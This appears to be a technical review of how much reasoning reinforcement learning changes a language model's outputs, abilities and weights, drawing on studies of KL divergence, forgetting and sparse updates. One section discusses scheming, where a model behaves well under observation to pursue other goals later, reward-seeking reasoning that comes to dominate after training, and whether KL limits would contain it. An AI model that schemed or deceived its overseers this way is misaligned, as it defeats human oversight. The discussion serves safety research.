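# How far reasoning reinforcement learning moves a language model from its base

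## Reasoning RL and the ways of measuring distance from a base model

Reasoning reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of large language models. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, let it write out its reasoning, and adjust it to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. According to Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this kind of training successfully. The rest of the industry soon adopted it, and scores in mathematics and programming rose substantially. Yet several studies find that the trained model stays close to the model it started from. These studies use "close" in more than one sense, and readers can easily mistake a result about one kind of closeness for a result about another.

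### From pretraining to checkable rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Pretraining sets the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that its predictions fit a very large body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, a gambling statute and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

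The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them token by token. On-policy methods come after SFT and train the model on its own answers. In the older of these, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network trained to predict people's preferences scores each answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the second network with a checking program.

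For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the model's final answer, which must be in an agreed format, and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs unit tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation. Lambert describes the effect as making behaviour that works occasionally in the starting model work reliably. This is called elicitation, as opposed to teaching the model something new.

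"Base model" here means the model that reinforcement learning started from, which may already have been fine-tuned. *Tulu 3* applied RLVR after SFT and preference training. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows a run on OLMo-2-7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A distance measured from a base that has already had SFT leaves out the changes SFT made.

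### One training step

Much of the work on RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simplified form of the PPO algorithm. GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead of using an extra network to predict rewards, as PPO does.

Suppose the current model writes eight answers to a question, with enough randomness that they differ, and the program finds two of them correct. Each answer $i$ then receives an advantage, which is its reward $r_i$ measured against the group of $G$ answers:

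$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so a correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Leaving clipping and penalties aside for a moment, the weights $\theta$ move a small step in the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

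where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $q$ the question, $o_{i,t}$ the $t$-th token of answer $i$ and $|o_i|$ the answer's length. Each gradient term points toward weights that would make that token more probable at that place. The step therefore pushes up the tokens of the two correct answers and pushes down the tokens of the six wrong ones. The updated model writes fresh answers, and the cycle repeats.

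*FIPO* (2026) points out that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. A pointless remark in a correct solution therefore gets the same push as the decisive step. But pointless remarks also appear in wrong answers, so over many groups their pushes should largely cancel, leaving a net push for whatever appears more often when the answer is right.

The step also acts directly only on text the model already writes. If all eight answers are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any reward that gives most answers in a group the same score. Lambert reports that, for this reason, many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

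Developers often take several gradient steps on one batch of answers, and the model drifts away from the version that sampled them. Clipping is meant to limit this drift. For each token, the algorithm divides its current probability by its probability when the answer was sampled. Once that ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$ for a token with positive advantage, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ for one with negative advantage, the token's gradient drops to zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with positive advantage that starts the round at 2% has no gradient above 2.4%. Clipping slows the model's movement but doesn't bound the total, because each new batch is compared with the latest sampling model rather than the base. Thirteen rounds of 20% growth are enough to take the token from 2% to 20%.

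The optional KL penalty does put a price on the total. It subtracts $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the objective, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the base, and $\beta$ is a weight that the developer picks. (The next part defines the divergence itself.) The best possible model under this objective has a simple form, which Lambert derives:

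$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the probability of each correct answer $y$ to a question $x$ grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to that of any wrong answer. The correct answers keep the same relative probabilities among themselves as in the reference model.

Many recipes for reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. Lambert says this is because checkable rewards are harder to over-optimize than a learned reward model, and because developers of long runs wanted the model to explore freely. GLM-5 and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no such penalty. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set $\beta$ to zero. The OLMo run also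 set $\beta$ to zero. Over about a million episodes, its reward climbed while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated. Lambert suggests that a run without the penalty may still end up near its base because on-policy sampling keeps each update near text to which the model already assigns high probability.

### KL divergence, per token and per answer

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ over the same outcomes is

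$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and it grows as $P$ puts more weight on outcomes that are unlikely under $Q$. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Take a point in an answer where only two tokens are in play. The base model gives one of them 2%, perhaps a word that opens a second look at the previous line, and gives the other 98%. After training the figures are 20% and 80%. With the trained model first, the divergence is

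$$0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.02} + 0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.98} \approx 0.46 - 0.16 = 0.30 \text{ nats}$$

Put the base model first and the same change comes to about 0.15 nats.

The gap between the two directions can be far wider than that. Suppose a base model solves a kind of problem by algebra half the time and by geometry the other half, and a trained model always uses algebra. With the trained model first, the divergence is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, because the base also uses algebra half the time. With the base first, it is infinite, because the trained model never uses geometry. A reported KL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model came first. The KL penalty puts the trained model first, an order usually called reverse KL. Lambert shows that SFT corresponds to the opposite order, because minimizing its loss is the same as minimizing the divergence with the example data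 first and the model second.

A whole answer is a sequence of tokens, and a chain rule connects the two scales. For a trained model $\pi$ and a base model $\pi_0$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

so the KL of the answer is the sum of the expected per-token KLs. The proof, which *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets out in a few lines, rests on the fact that an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The text before each token has to come from the first-named model, a condition that *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) stresses. A researcher can also measure per-token divergences on human solutions or on the base model's own answers, and the numbers may be informative,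 but they don't add up to the KL of an answer.

Now suppose the change from 2% to 20% occurs at one token in 50, and the two models agree exactly everywhere else. The average is 0.30 / 50, or 0.006 nats per token, but an answer of 5,000 tokens has a hundred such changes, so its total divergence is about 30 nats. *VeriCache* (2026), a paper on compressing the memory that a model uses while it writes, states the general result that if the expected KL at every token is at least $\varepsilon$, the total over $T$ tokens is at least $\varepsilon T$. Reasoning training also tends to lengthen answers, so the total can rise while the average stays the same.

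Thirty nats means that the trained model typically gives its own answer about ten trillion times the probability the base model gives it. The change is less drastic than that sounds, because the ratio is for one exact string of 5,000 tokens. A correct solution can take an enormous number of forms, and the base model may write some of them quite often.

In practice, researchers estimate the figure by sampling answers from the trained model and adding up the differences in log-probability. In the example, each altered place adds 2.30 nats a fifth of the time and subtracts 0.20 otherwise. If the places are independent, the total for a single answer averages 30, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a handful of answers gives only a rough estimate.

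### Outputs, weights and abilities

Two models are close in outputs when they give similar probabilities to the same text. There are several ways to measure this distance. In the worked example, it is 0.006 nats for the average token and 30 nats for the answer, and the share of positions where anything changed is 2%.

Distance in weights measures how much training changed the model's parameters. The usual figure is update sparsity, the share of weights that training left unchanged within a stated tolerance, but the size of the changes can also be measured. Neither figure determines how much the outputs change. Many units in a neural network are interchangeable, and swapping two of them along with their connections alters thousands of weights without changing any output. Conversely, editing only the output-layer weights that score a single token can make the model repeat that token endlessly.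 Lambert notes that larger models have more room to change their parameters while the KL divergence stays small.

A short distance in abilities means the trained model solves few problems that the base model could not. Researchers test this by sampling many answers to each problem from the base model and checking whether any is correct.

Output distance is a poor measure of the abilities that training adds. If training makes a model open every answer with a fixed sentence to which the base gave a probability of $e^{-20}$, it adds 20 nats of output distance but no meaningful ability. If training instead teaches the model a secret ten-digit code, which a base model that guesses each digit evenly would produce once in ten billion attempts, it adds $10 \ln 10$, or about 23 nats. Spread over a 5,000-token answer, that is 0.0046 nats per token, less than the 0.006 of the earlier example, where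 the model only learned to do more often something it already did one time in fifty. RLVR with a reward of 1 or 0 would almost never find the code, because almost no sampled answer would contain it, but SFT on a document that includes the code could teach it easily.

The amount of training also doesn't settle how far a model has moved from its base. A commenter on the LessWrong post *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong* uses "light RLHF" to mean training that steers a model without teaching it anything qualitatively new. The commenter grants that a small amount of reinforcement learning could in principle move a model very far, but doubts that it does so in practice.

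### Why the distance matters

One reason for these measurements is concern about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training or under observation in order to pursue other goals later. Many different goals could give a model a reason to scheme, so training that selects for high reward might select for schemers, and more optimization gives it more chances to find and strengthen such reasoning. *Physics of RL*, a post built on a toy mathematical model, treats the related case of reasoning that aims at reward itself. In the toy model, such reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the reinforcement learning is diverse enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more diversity is needed. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that the assistant character set by earlier fine-tuning may not hold up under reinforcement learning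 that uses at least as much computation as pretraining. If this is right, limiting optimization, by a ceiling on KL or by some other means, might keep schemers rare. The limit would sacrifice little capability if a short move away from the base model delivers most of the gains, and much more if they need a long one. It is also uncertain how much protection the limit would give. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, a KL constraint to it no longer reliably controls an advanced agent.

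## How far the outputs shift

Researchers who have compared a model's output probabilities before and after reinforcement learning mostly find a small shift, and those who also measured SFT find that it causes a much larger one. They disagree about why, and about how much they can infer from the size of the shift about what the model has kept or lost.

### Learning one task without losing the others

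In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied catastrophic forgetting, a model's tendency to get worse at tasks it could already do when it is trained on a new one. They started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained it separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, where the model has to write correct calls to external programs. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty.

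The mathematics data had final answers but no worked solutions for SFT, so Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1 and kept one that reached the right answer. This gave them solutions for 96% of the problems. They did the same for chemistry with GPT-4o.

A gentler SFT run forgets less but also learns less, so comparing one SFT run with one reinforcement learning run would have shown little. The researchers instead trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and scored each one on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. They kept the models within two accuracy points of the best available trade-off and fitted a curve for each method. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose.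 With SFT they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop on the old benchmarks. The pattern also appeared in a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, which was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

Benchmark scores can fall for superficial reasons, such as a habit of answering in a new format. To check for this, one study compared the trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the base model's, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change. Models with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

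The size of the gap probably depends on the teacher. DeepSeek R1 writes long reasoning in its own style, so a small model that imitates it has to change its writing style as well as improve at solving problems. The largest language model that Shenfeld and colleagues trained with RL had 3 billion weights. They repeated only the SFT runs at 7 and 14 billion weights, on chemistry, and found the same trade-off at each size.

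### The forgetting law

They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. Running reinforcement learning on a language model hundreds of times would take too much compute, so they built a toy task, ParityMNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network is given a picture of a digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, much as a mathematics problem can have many valid solutions. They pretrained a small network on this task and on pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They did about 500 runs per method, varying the settings.

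When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence from the base network, the reinforcement learning runs and the SFT runs fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. They call this an empirical forgetting law. The predictor is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

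where $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ the base model and $\pi$ the trained one. Here the base comes first. With the trained model first, the $R^2$ was 0.93, so the toy task does little to settle which order matters. Other candidates did worse. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, reached 0.80. Measures of how much the weights had changed came to between 0.34 and 0.58, and measures of change in the network's internal activations to 0.52 and 0.55.

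In the language models, the same kind of fit gave an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They may be right, but the scatter could also come from a cause of forgetting that KL does not measure.

The law uses only prompts from the new task, which is convenient because nobody can list everything a language model could do before. A low value therefore does not measure how the outputs moved on other prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues infer that movement from six benchmarks, so a change in behaviour that appeared only outside the new task and those benchmarks would affect neither the value nor the benchmark results.

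They also constructed the labels that should cause the least forgetting. Suppose the base network sees a 4 and gives 18% to each even digit and 2% to each odd one. The closest distribution that is always correct keeps the base's proportions among the even digits, so it gives 20% to each. The KL divergence, with the trained model first, is $\ln(0.20/0.18)$, or 0.11 nats. One of their ordinary SFT runs instead labelled every even digit as 0. A network that learns this perfectly has shifted by $\ln(1/0.18)$, or 1.71 nats, and is no more accurate than one that learns the closest distribution. SFT on the closest distribution, which they call the oracle, caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this toy task, then, the training method affected forgetting only through the distribution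 the network learned.

### Why sampling from the current model keeps it close

GRPO differs from SFT in at least two ways that could explain the smaller shift. It trains on the model's own answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences on the chemistry questions by adding two more objectives. 1–0 REINFORCE samples from the current model but trains only on the right answers. SimPO also pushes wrong answers down, but all its examples come from outside the model. At a given accuracy, the two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, had a much smaller KL than SFT and SimPO, so pushing wrong answers down does not seem to be what keeps the model close to its base.

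Their theoretical argument starts from a simple fact about filtering. Let $p$ be the current model's distribution over answers and $S$ the set of correct ones. For any distribution $q$ that puts all its weight on correct answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$, the distribution left after discarding the model's wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. So filtering a model's own answers gives the nearest distribution that is always correct. If the model is right a quarter of the time, that distribution is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, from the model's original distribution.

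With a reward of 1 or 0, each policy-gradient step moves the model partway toward its own filtered distribution, and the model then samples again. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. The proof's two main conditions are that the possible models form an exponential family and that each round fits the filtered distribution either exactly or with errors that add up to a finite total.

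They acknowledge that neural networks don't in general form such a family. The condition on each round may be even further from practice, because real training takes a small step and then resamples. Suppose a model gives 40% to one correct answer, 10% to another and 50% to wrong ones. The nearest always-correct policy keeps the 4 to 1 ratio between the correct answers. But if each answer has its own adjustable score (its logit), a small step raises the common answer's score four times as much as the rare one's, and the ratio widens. Reinforcement learning should then overshoot the closest solution and concentrate on the answers the model already favoured. This would fit the toy result, where the oracle forgot less than reinforcement learning.

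The theorem and the law also measure KL divergence in opposite directions. The law puts the base model first, and in that direction the divergence is infinite if the base sometimes errs and the trained policy never does. The theorem therefore does not bound the quantity that predicted forgetting.

### KL values for individual models

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The target tasks were IFEval (following explicit instructions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). The paper compares GRPO with a KL penalty of weight 0.05, ordinary SFT on answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and Self-SFT, which trains on the base model's own correct answers. For the two smallest models, it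 also estimates KL(base ‖ trained) on the target task. The table gives that KL, followed in brackets by the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Base model | Training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRPO | 2.6 (1.6) | 4.1 (0.3) | 70.6 (−0.6) |
| | Self-SFT | 52.4 (6.9) | 39.3 (34.6) | 796.7 (25.3) |
| | SFT | 61.1 (26.2) | 48.4 (28.9) | 1254.7 (24.2) |
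| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GRPO | 1.5 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.5) | 34.9 (0.9) |
| | Self-SFT | 25.0 (3.0) | 3.0 (14.0) | 896.1 (19.5) |
| | SFT | 47.8 (6.2) | 9.2 (11.9) | 846.6 (29.5) |

KL values in the hundreds are almost certainly totals over whole answers. GRPO's KL is 12 to 32 times smaller than SFT's, and GRPO's KL penalty may account for part of this difference. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the balance between gains and forgetting stayed about the same, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

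GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT even when it improved the model more on the training task. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 60.4 points from GRPO and lost nothing on the other tasks, while it gained 25.5 points from SFT and lost 36.4 on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues also measured how often the model's replies beat GPT-4's on a conversational benchmark, which is far from any of the training tasks. The model won 41.6% of the time before training, between 41.2% and 43.1% after GRPO, and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown.

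The numbers fit the forgetting law only loosely. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across all the models, methods and tasks they compared, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO on Countdown moved the Llama model by a KL of 70.6 with no forgetting, while Self-SFT on MMLU moved the Qwen model by only 3.0 with 14 points of forgetting. No single curve fits both results, though one might still hold within each task.

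Each KL figure is also an average over only 100 examples. That is enough to separate methods whose averages differ tenfold, but it would usually miss a large change on a small fraction of prompts. If training shifted the answers to one prompt in a thousand by 100 nats and left the rest unchanged, the average over all prompts would rise by only 0.1 nats, and a sample of 100 would include no affected prompt nine times out of ten.

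Self-SFT is the hardest result to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. The base model's own correct answers are samples from the nearest always-correct distribution, the language-model equivalent of the oracle, yet training on them moved these models far and made them forget a lot. This is probably because Chen and colleagues drew only five answers per prompt, and a model trained repeatedly on so few samples learns those particular strings rather than the whole distribution. Lower learning rates reduced the forgetting, but then Self-SFT could not reach the same accuracy even with more passes over the data. When they generated fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass, Self-SFT did at least about as well on the target task as ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. Staying close to the base model seems to require new samples as the model changes.

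Chen and colleagues explain the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning by distance from the policy that training aims for, rather than distance from the base. SFT minimizes KL(target ‖ model), while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model ‖ target). The second objective is usually called mode-seeking because it lets the model settle on one peak of the target distribution and ignore the others. Reinforcement learning should therefore cause more forgetting, since an old ability could be one of the ignored peaks.

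They tested the idea with bell curves in one dimension, where one peak stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, the mode-seeking objective caused slightly more forgetting than the SFT objective, as expected. When the model covered 90% more of the new peak, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak under the mode-seeking objective and 0.64 under the SFT objective. They then gave the model two peaks, the second lying part of the way toward the new task. Under the SFT objective, the model lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak. Under the mode-seeking objective, its nearer peak moved to the new task and the old one stayed almost intact. When they put the target further away, the model began to forget under reinforcement learning as well.

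On this account, reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because a pretrained model already has some behaviour near the new task, and on-policy training shifts that behaviour without disturbing the rest. The simulation gives more intuition than evidence, since two bell curves are a very rough stand-in for a language model. It suggests that this protection should fail when the base model has nothing close to what the task needs.

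### Where in an answer the change falls

The KL for a whole answer doesn't show whether the model shifted slightly at every token or a lot at a few. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines individual tokens, comparing Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights, with two models that others had trained from it. One was trained with SimpleRL, a recipe that uses GRPO, and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise by 28% instead of 20% before clipping stops the gradient.

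They let each trained model write 32 answers to every problem in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and ran both the trained model and the base over that text. At each position they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}+\pi_{\mathrm{RL}})$$

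which is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. An SFT model trained on 42,000 examples derived from DeepSeek R1 had many more changed positions. Meng and colleagues found similarly sparse shifts on the 2025 exam, on graduate-level science questions, in a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, and in a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights that had trained for nearly twice as many steps as their 7-billion-weight models.

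The percentages depend partly on how Meng and colleagues measured divergence. At each position, these models sample only from the most likely tokens that together reach 70%, and the comparison uses the distributions after that cut. If both models give the same token more than 70%, the cut leaves that token with a probability of 100% in both, and the divergence is zero. The change from 2% to 20% in the earlier worked example would therefore not register. Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimated full distributions and report that the pattern held. But even on full distributions, that change has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.05, half their 0.1 threshold for a high-divergence position.

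Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$, so it also compresses the largest shifts. If the trained model is certain of a token to which the base gave 1%, the divergence is 0.67 and the KL, with the trained model first, is 4.6 nats. If the base gave the token one chance in a billion, the figures are 0.69 and 20.7. A share of changed positions therefore can't be converted into a KL for the answer. A small share can also mean many changes, since 17% of a 3,600-token answer is about 600 positions.

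The changed positions tend to come near the start of an answer, where the model picks an approach, and to a lesser degree near the end, where it formats the result and stops. Individual answers vary widely, with scattered spikes in divergence throughout. Numerals and operators mostly stay the same, while function words and reasoning terms change more often. The word alone is a poor predictor of divergence, since "the" is among the most common words at high-divergence positions, yet the base and trained models agree at most of its occurrences.

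SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the base model was already undecided between several tokens, while DAPO also changed some where the base had been confident. To isolate the effect of clipping, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO at limits of 20% and 28%. The 20% limit changed fewer positions, but its largest shifts were bigger. Across the checkpoints of a DAPO run on this model, divergence from the base kept growing, fastest at the positions that had already changed most.

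At the changed positions, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. The base model had given that token a probability below 1% in only about 5% of cases under DAPO and almost none under SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter, since the stronger model made more of them.

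### Swapping tokens between the models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the changed positions account for the gains. They generated text with the base model and computed its divergence from the trained model at each step. Wherever the divergence passed a threshold, they drew the next token from the trained model, then continued with the base model. They also ran the reverse experiment, inserting tokens from the base model into the trained model's answers. The counts below exclude swaps in which both models produced the same token.

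| Exam | Trained with | Direction | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL tokens into base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| | SimpleRL | base tokens into RL | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| | DAPO | RL tokens into base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| | DAPO | base tokens into RL | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
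| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL tokens into base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| | SimpleRL | base tokens into RL | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| | DAPO | RL tokens into base | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% | over 33% |
| | DAPO | base tokens into RL | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy rose or fell gradually with the number of swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Most of the inserted base tokens were plausible and often meant nearly the same thing as the tokens they replaced, but they changed the rest of the answer.

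This is good evidence that the gains depend on a small share of positions. But the trained model has to run at every step to determine where to intervene and what to write, so the result doesn't show that a developer could get the same gains by teaching the base model 38 tokens. The reverse swap, which inserts base tokens into the trained model's output, is harder to interpret. On the 2025 exam, the SimpleRL model with base tokens inserted scored below the base model, so the swaps probably do some damage beyond removing what training added.

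Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, members of the same Alibaba team, added a control. They worked with three pairs of models, of 14 and 32 billion weights, and replaced base tokens at random positions as well as at selected ones. Random replacement raised accuracy much more slowly. They also compared ways of selecting. The best was the signed difference

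$$\Delta\log p = \log\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{Base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

for the token $y_t$ that the base had just drawn. Replacing the token when this was strongly negative recovered the trained model's accuracy with about 10% of tokens replaced. Selecting by KL divergence took more replacements, and selecting by the base's uncertainty took more still.

Part of the advantage comes from how the rule works. The signed difference flags a position only when the base drew a token that is unlikely under the trained model, while divergence flags every position where the models disagree, even if the base happened to draw the token most likely under the trained model.

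The difference between a trained model and its base can also be used to move the model further than training did. While running the DAPO model, Huang and colleagues increased its difference from the base by a tenth at about 5% of positions, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 52.5% to 55.3%. Intervening at 20% of positions gave no further gain (55.1%). The improvement is modest and comes from one exam, but it suggests that training may have stopped a little short of the best point in the direction it was moving the model.

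### Why the changes are sparse

Huang and colleagues trace the sparsity to the gradient. For a token with probability $\pi$ that clipping has not affected, the total size of the push on the model's output scores is

$$2\,|w|\,(1-\pi)$$

where $w$ is the advantage times the probability ratio used in clipping. A token at 2% gets a push of 1.96 times $|w|$, and a token at 98% gets 0.04 times. Unlikely tokens therefore receive large pushes, although the model rarely draws them.

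The average push also depends on how often each token is sampled. At a position split 98 to 2, it is $0.98 \times 0.04 + 0.02 \times 1.96$, or about 0.08 times $|w|$. At an even split, it is $|w|$. So even before pushes from right and wrong answers cancel, a position where the model is nearly certain receives about a thirteenth of the push that an evenly split one does. Models are nearly certain about most tokens in a solution, such as digits copied from the previous line, and this alone would leave most positions almost unchanged.

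To test whether the unlikely tokens matter, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO but barred the model from drawing the least likely tokens during training. Limiting it to the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability lowered final performance substantially, and tighter limits lowered it sharply. Some of the loss may arise because the filtered training answers come from a slightly different distribution from the one the update assumes. The filter also has a direct effect. In the earlier example, where the base gives one token 98% and the other 2%, the 95% filter removes the 2% token, so the model would never draw it there and training would have no correct answers with which to raise it to 20%.

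## How many weights change

A change in output confined to a few tokens could come from slight changes to every weight or from changes to only some of them, so researchers have compared the weights directly. The best-known count suggests that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged, but much of that result depends on how computers store numbers.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten publicly released models with the models their developers had started from. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights had the same value before and after reinforcement learning. In models trained with SFT, only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged. The largest model was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its pretrained V3 model with GRPO for more than 8,000 steps, with no SFT. Of its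 671 billion weights, 86.0% were unchanged and about 94 billion changed.

Six of the ten models, including the one at 96.0%, learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers. The four on-policy models, which learned from their own fresh samples, ranged from 68.5% to 86.0%.

### What counts as unchanged

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. They also repeated the count for most of the models with tighter tolerances, and the effect varied widely:

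| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME (on-policy, also rewards intermediate steps) | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO (fixed preference data) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% | not reported |

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to any fixed tolerance. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. A weight that goes from 0.000001 to 0.000002 has doubled, yet it counts as unchanged under the fixed tolerance. Any weight smaller than about 0.002 can move to the next stored value without counting as changed.

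Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value stayed identical. On their set of more recent models, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8%.

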